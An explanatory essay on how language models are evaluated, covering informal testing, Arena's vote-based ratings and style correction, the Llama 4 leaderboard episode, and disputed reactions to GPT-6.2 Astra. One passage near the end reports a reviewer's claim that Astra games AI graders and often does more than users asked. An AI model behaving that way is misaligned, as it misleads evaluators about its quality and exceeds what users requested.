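Companies that build products on language models also use informal checks, even when they have formal tests. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who worked on such products in health care, law, education and other fields. They found ten evaluation practices, ranging from vibe checks to work on how the organization handles evaluation. They also cite a study at Microsoft, in which teams spent 76.6% of their evaluation effort on manual testing and only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms.

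People still use informal checks partly because some qualities are hard to define in advance. The team behind Google's NotebookLM wanted to know whether its AI-generated podcasts were entertaining, and found that yes-or-no ratings and rating scales didn't capture humor well. Van der Maden and colleagues think people will continue to need manual testing, because a model's output varies and its quality depends on context. They want teams to make their informal checks more systematic instead of abandoning them. Earlier researchers had treated manual testing as a stopgap until better metrics arrived.

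The gap in their title is between having test results and knowing what to change. Most of the people they interviewed had built a product around someone else's model, with its own prompt and often a search system that finds documents for the model. A failure could come from any of these parts.

Suppose a company's chatbot tells an employee that she has 20 days of vacation when she has 25. The chatbot's search may have found last year's policy. The prompt may have required such a short answer that the model left out an exception. Or the model may have misread the right document. Neither a score of 80% on a set of test questions nor a tester's impression that the chatbot is a bit unreliable would show which of these happened.

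The team could find the cause by changing one part at a time. It could paste the correct policy into the prompt by hand and ask again. If the answer is right, the search was probably at fault. If it is still wrong, the team could remove the instruction to be brief. It would need to repeat each step, because one correct answer after a change means little if the chatbot already gets the question right half the time. Five correct answers in a row would then happen by luck only 3% of the time.

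An instruction that fixes the answer about vacation may make the answers about sick leave worse, so the team also has to rerun questions that already worked. People who vibe-test tend to skip this step because they look at what they have just changed.

Van der Maden and colleagues conducted 19 interviews between February and May 2025, enough to show that this gap exists and describe it, but not to measure how common it is. The participants' tools have probably changed since then, but better models don't remove the need to find out which part of a product failed.

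### How votes become a rating

Some of the problems with individual impressions disappear when thousands of people contribute. Arena, the company that published the BullshitBench results, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types in any prompt and gets replies from two anonymous models. The visitor then votes for one reply or declares a tie, and only afterwards learns which models wrote them.

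The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from pairwise contests. Each model has a single number R, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A model rated 100 points higher should win 64% of the votes, and one rated 200 points higher should win 76%. The software calculates the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. These ratings can also be used to compare models that have never been paired. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A should be rated about 200 points above C.

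A vote doesn't reveal why someone preferred a reply. Visitors often favor longer replies and ones with headings, lists and bold text, even when the content is no better. In 2024 the site introduced a correction called style control, which adds the difference in style between the two replies to the model:

$$\log\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})}=\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma\,(z_A-z_B)$$

Here β is a model's strength apart from style, z measures a feature such as length, and γ is how strongly that feature affects votes. The published ratings are β on a different scale. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer replies, which multiplies its odds of winning by 1.5. It will win 60% of the votes and appear 70 points stronger. With style control, the software can attribute those 70 points to length.

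Length had by far the largest effect of the features in the correction. But a reply may be longer because it explains more, and the formula treats useful explanation and padding the same way. Correcting for length could therefore remove some of the credit that the beginner in Itzhak and colleagues' experiment would have given GPT-OSS-20B for its patient explanations.

### The Llama 4 that people couldn't download

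In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. Meta disclosed in the fine print that the score belonged to an experimental chat version optimized for conversation, and people who downloaded Maverick got a different model.

After complaints, the site published about 2,000 of the votes with the replies. The experimental version wrote long, enthusiastic answers with many emojis. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized, and they changed their rules. They also added the downloadable version, which ranked about 32nd.

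The visitors who voted probably did prefer the chatty version, but it was a mistake to treat its rating as evidence about another model with the same name. The episode is also unusually good evidence of how much extra conversational training can change people's opinion of a model, although the two versions may have differed in more than style.

Meta had also tested 27 private versions on the site before the release (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion*), which gave it many chances to find one that people liked. Choosing the highest-rated version tends to overstate how good it is, just as an enthusiast's best result from many tries does. If all 27 had been equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would have been about 20 points too high on average. That is far too little to explain a drop of 30 places, so most of the difference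 must have been real.

### An average of people who disagree

Even with accurate labels and a perfect correction for style, a rating describes an average voter who may not exist. Itzhak and colleagues' results show how this could happen. Suppose their four users voted on the answers to the original prompts. The formula above converts each user's share of votes for GPT-5.1 into the model's lead or deficit against GPT-OSS-20B.

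| Who votes | Votes for GPT-5.1 | Rating difference |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners only | 3% | −604 |
| All four groups equally | 26% | −184 |
| Three-quarters advanced developers, the rest split equally | 69% | +141 |
| Advanced developers only | 91% | +402 |

GPT-5.1 can come out far behind or well ahead depending on who visits the site, even if the models and everyone's tastes stay the same. An advanced developer who relied on the second row would choose a model that loses nine times out of ten by the developer's own standards.

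More votes would make the 26% more precise but wouldn't reveal the disagreement behind it, because the same figure could come from voters who all have the same mild preference and choose GPT-5.1 about one time in four. To tell these cases apart, the site would have to compare several votes by the same person. A person's votes on two different questions would favor the same model 62% of the time if everyone had the same preference, and 90% of the time with the four groups.

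Arena also publishes separate rankings for subjects such as coding and creative writing. These help when people disagree because they have different tasks, but they help less here, since all four users had the same programming problems and wanted different kinds of answer.

### One release, task by task

The reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra are an example of such disagreements outside an experiment. OpenAI released Astra on November 17, 2026, together with the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as a model for people's hardest projects. Ten days after the release, Mowshowitz reviewed the reactions and found that some people liked Astra but most of the feedback was negative.

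Theo Browne, a developer with a large following, called GPT-6.2 Astra the worst model release in OpenAI's history. The Chinese news outlet 新智元 put that verdict in the headline of its report, *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026). But the report also lists many strengths that Browne had conceded, and the reactions look much less extreme when sorted by task.

| Tester | Task | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
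| Browne | Reviewing work | Finds problems that other models miss |
| Browne | 3D graphics and games | World-class |
| Browne | Operating a computer | Extremely strong |
| Browne | Writing code | Quality much improved |
| Browne | Rewriting a large program | No progress after seven days |
| Dan Shipper | Writing | Worse than the previous Astra |

The large program was a version of the programming language TypeScript that Browne was having models rewrite in another language, Rust. He had spent more than $300,000 on it with various models. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) describes what seems to be the same test, in which the project performed worse after days of attempted improvements. Other early testers complained that the models got stuck in loops or gave up on a task too soon.

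These failures are consistent with Browne's praise. Finding a bug in someone else's code takes one good insight, while a project that runs for days also requires the model to detect when it isn't making progress. Someone who mainly wants code reviews could accept everything Browne reported and still choose Astra.

A team at the media company Every had already judged the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, differently for different tasks. According to Parrott, a staff writer there, the team would try it for writing, consulting work and visual prototypes, but would keep using Claude Fable 5.1 for a complicated product. Shipper, who founded Every, reported that the new version, GPT-6.2, was worse at writing, one of the areas where Astra had been most useful to the team.

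### Which version, at which setting

Some reviewers may have tested a different version of the model from the one OpenAI released. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the company had made substantial changes in the last three to four days before launch, and believed some reviewers had missed them. Shipper's team had started testing weeks before launch. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) reports that Matt Shumer, an entrepreneur with early access, called the model basically unusable eight minutes after it came out, so he can hardly have based this on the public version.

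This is the Llama 4 problem in reverse, since here the early version may have been the worse one. OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, but Browne, Shumer and Shipper could easily check it by rerunning their old prompts several times each on the public model. Mowshowitz's summary suggests that the late changes didn't solve everything, because he still found mostly negative feedback ten days after launch, though some of it probably dated from the first day.

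Settings also affect how Astra compares with its rivals. On a combined index of tests by the company Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 62 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. But Fable reached 65 only at its maximum reasoning setting, where it cost $26.54 per task compared with $4 for Astra. At the next setting down, Mowshowitz notes, it also scored 62. One tester could reasonably report that Fable is the better model, and another that Astra is just as good and much cheaper. (Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ for a similar reason.)

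Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, found Astra very unstable and strange. He is one of the researchers who asked GPT-4o the same questions 100 times each, so he knows how much a model's answers can vary. If Astra is unstable, people who try it only a few times will disagree about it more than about a steadier model, even if they use the same prompts.

### What counted as good

Some testers saw much the same behavior but valued it differently. OpenAI says that Astra's professional documents contain fewer empty summaries and are more direct, as people in finance, law and consulting prefer. Shipper thinks that training made the model so concise that its output is sometimes hard to understand. DoNews' *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机* reports that he got short answers even to questions that needed a detailed explanation. A consultant who already knows the background may like a reply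 that leaves it out, but someone new to the subject will be lost. The beginner and the advanced developer described by Itzhak and colleagues disagreed about GPT-5.1 in much the same way.

People were similarly split over Astra's "alignment", which roughly means whether a model does what people want. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave Astra 37.6% on the alignment part of its benchmark, four times the previous best, largely because the model asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data in health care and insurance tasks. Mowshowitz considers it "pretty misaligned". He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else, and that it often does more than the user asked for. The two verdicts may describe different behavior, since a model could ask permission before sending a patient's file and still misjudge what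 the user wanted done with it.

If Mowshowitz is right about AI graders, tests that use them will rate Astra higher than tests judged by people. That could explain some of the difference between its benchmark results and its reception. But many of its best results, including the one on ARC-AGI-3, come from tests that don't depend on a grader's taste.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, partly agreed with the critics. He called the new models very smart but said the company still had work to do to make them nice to work with. Someone who judges a model by the hardest problem it can solve will therefore rate Astra higher than someone who judges it by how pleasant it is to use on an ordinary working day.

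Testers also compare a new model with what they expected. Mollick called GPT-6.2 OpenAI's first frontier release since GPT-4.5 in which he saw no clear improvement. That is a judgment about progress, and it could be true of an excellent model. Shumer had praised the previous Astra in a review that took 19 minutes to read and made it his first choice for most of his daily work. He didn't think GPT-6.2 was worth a full review, so readers know he rejected it but not which tasks he gave it.
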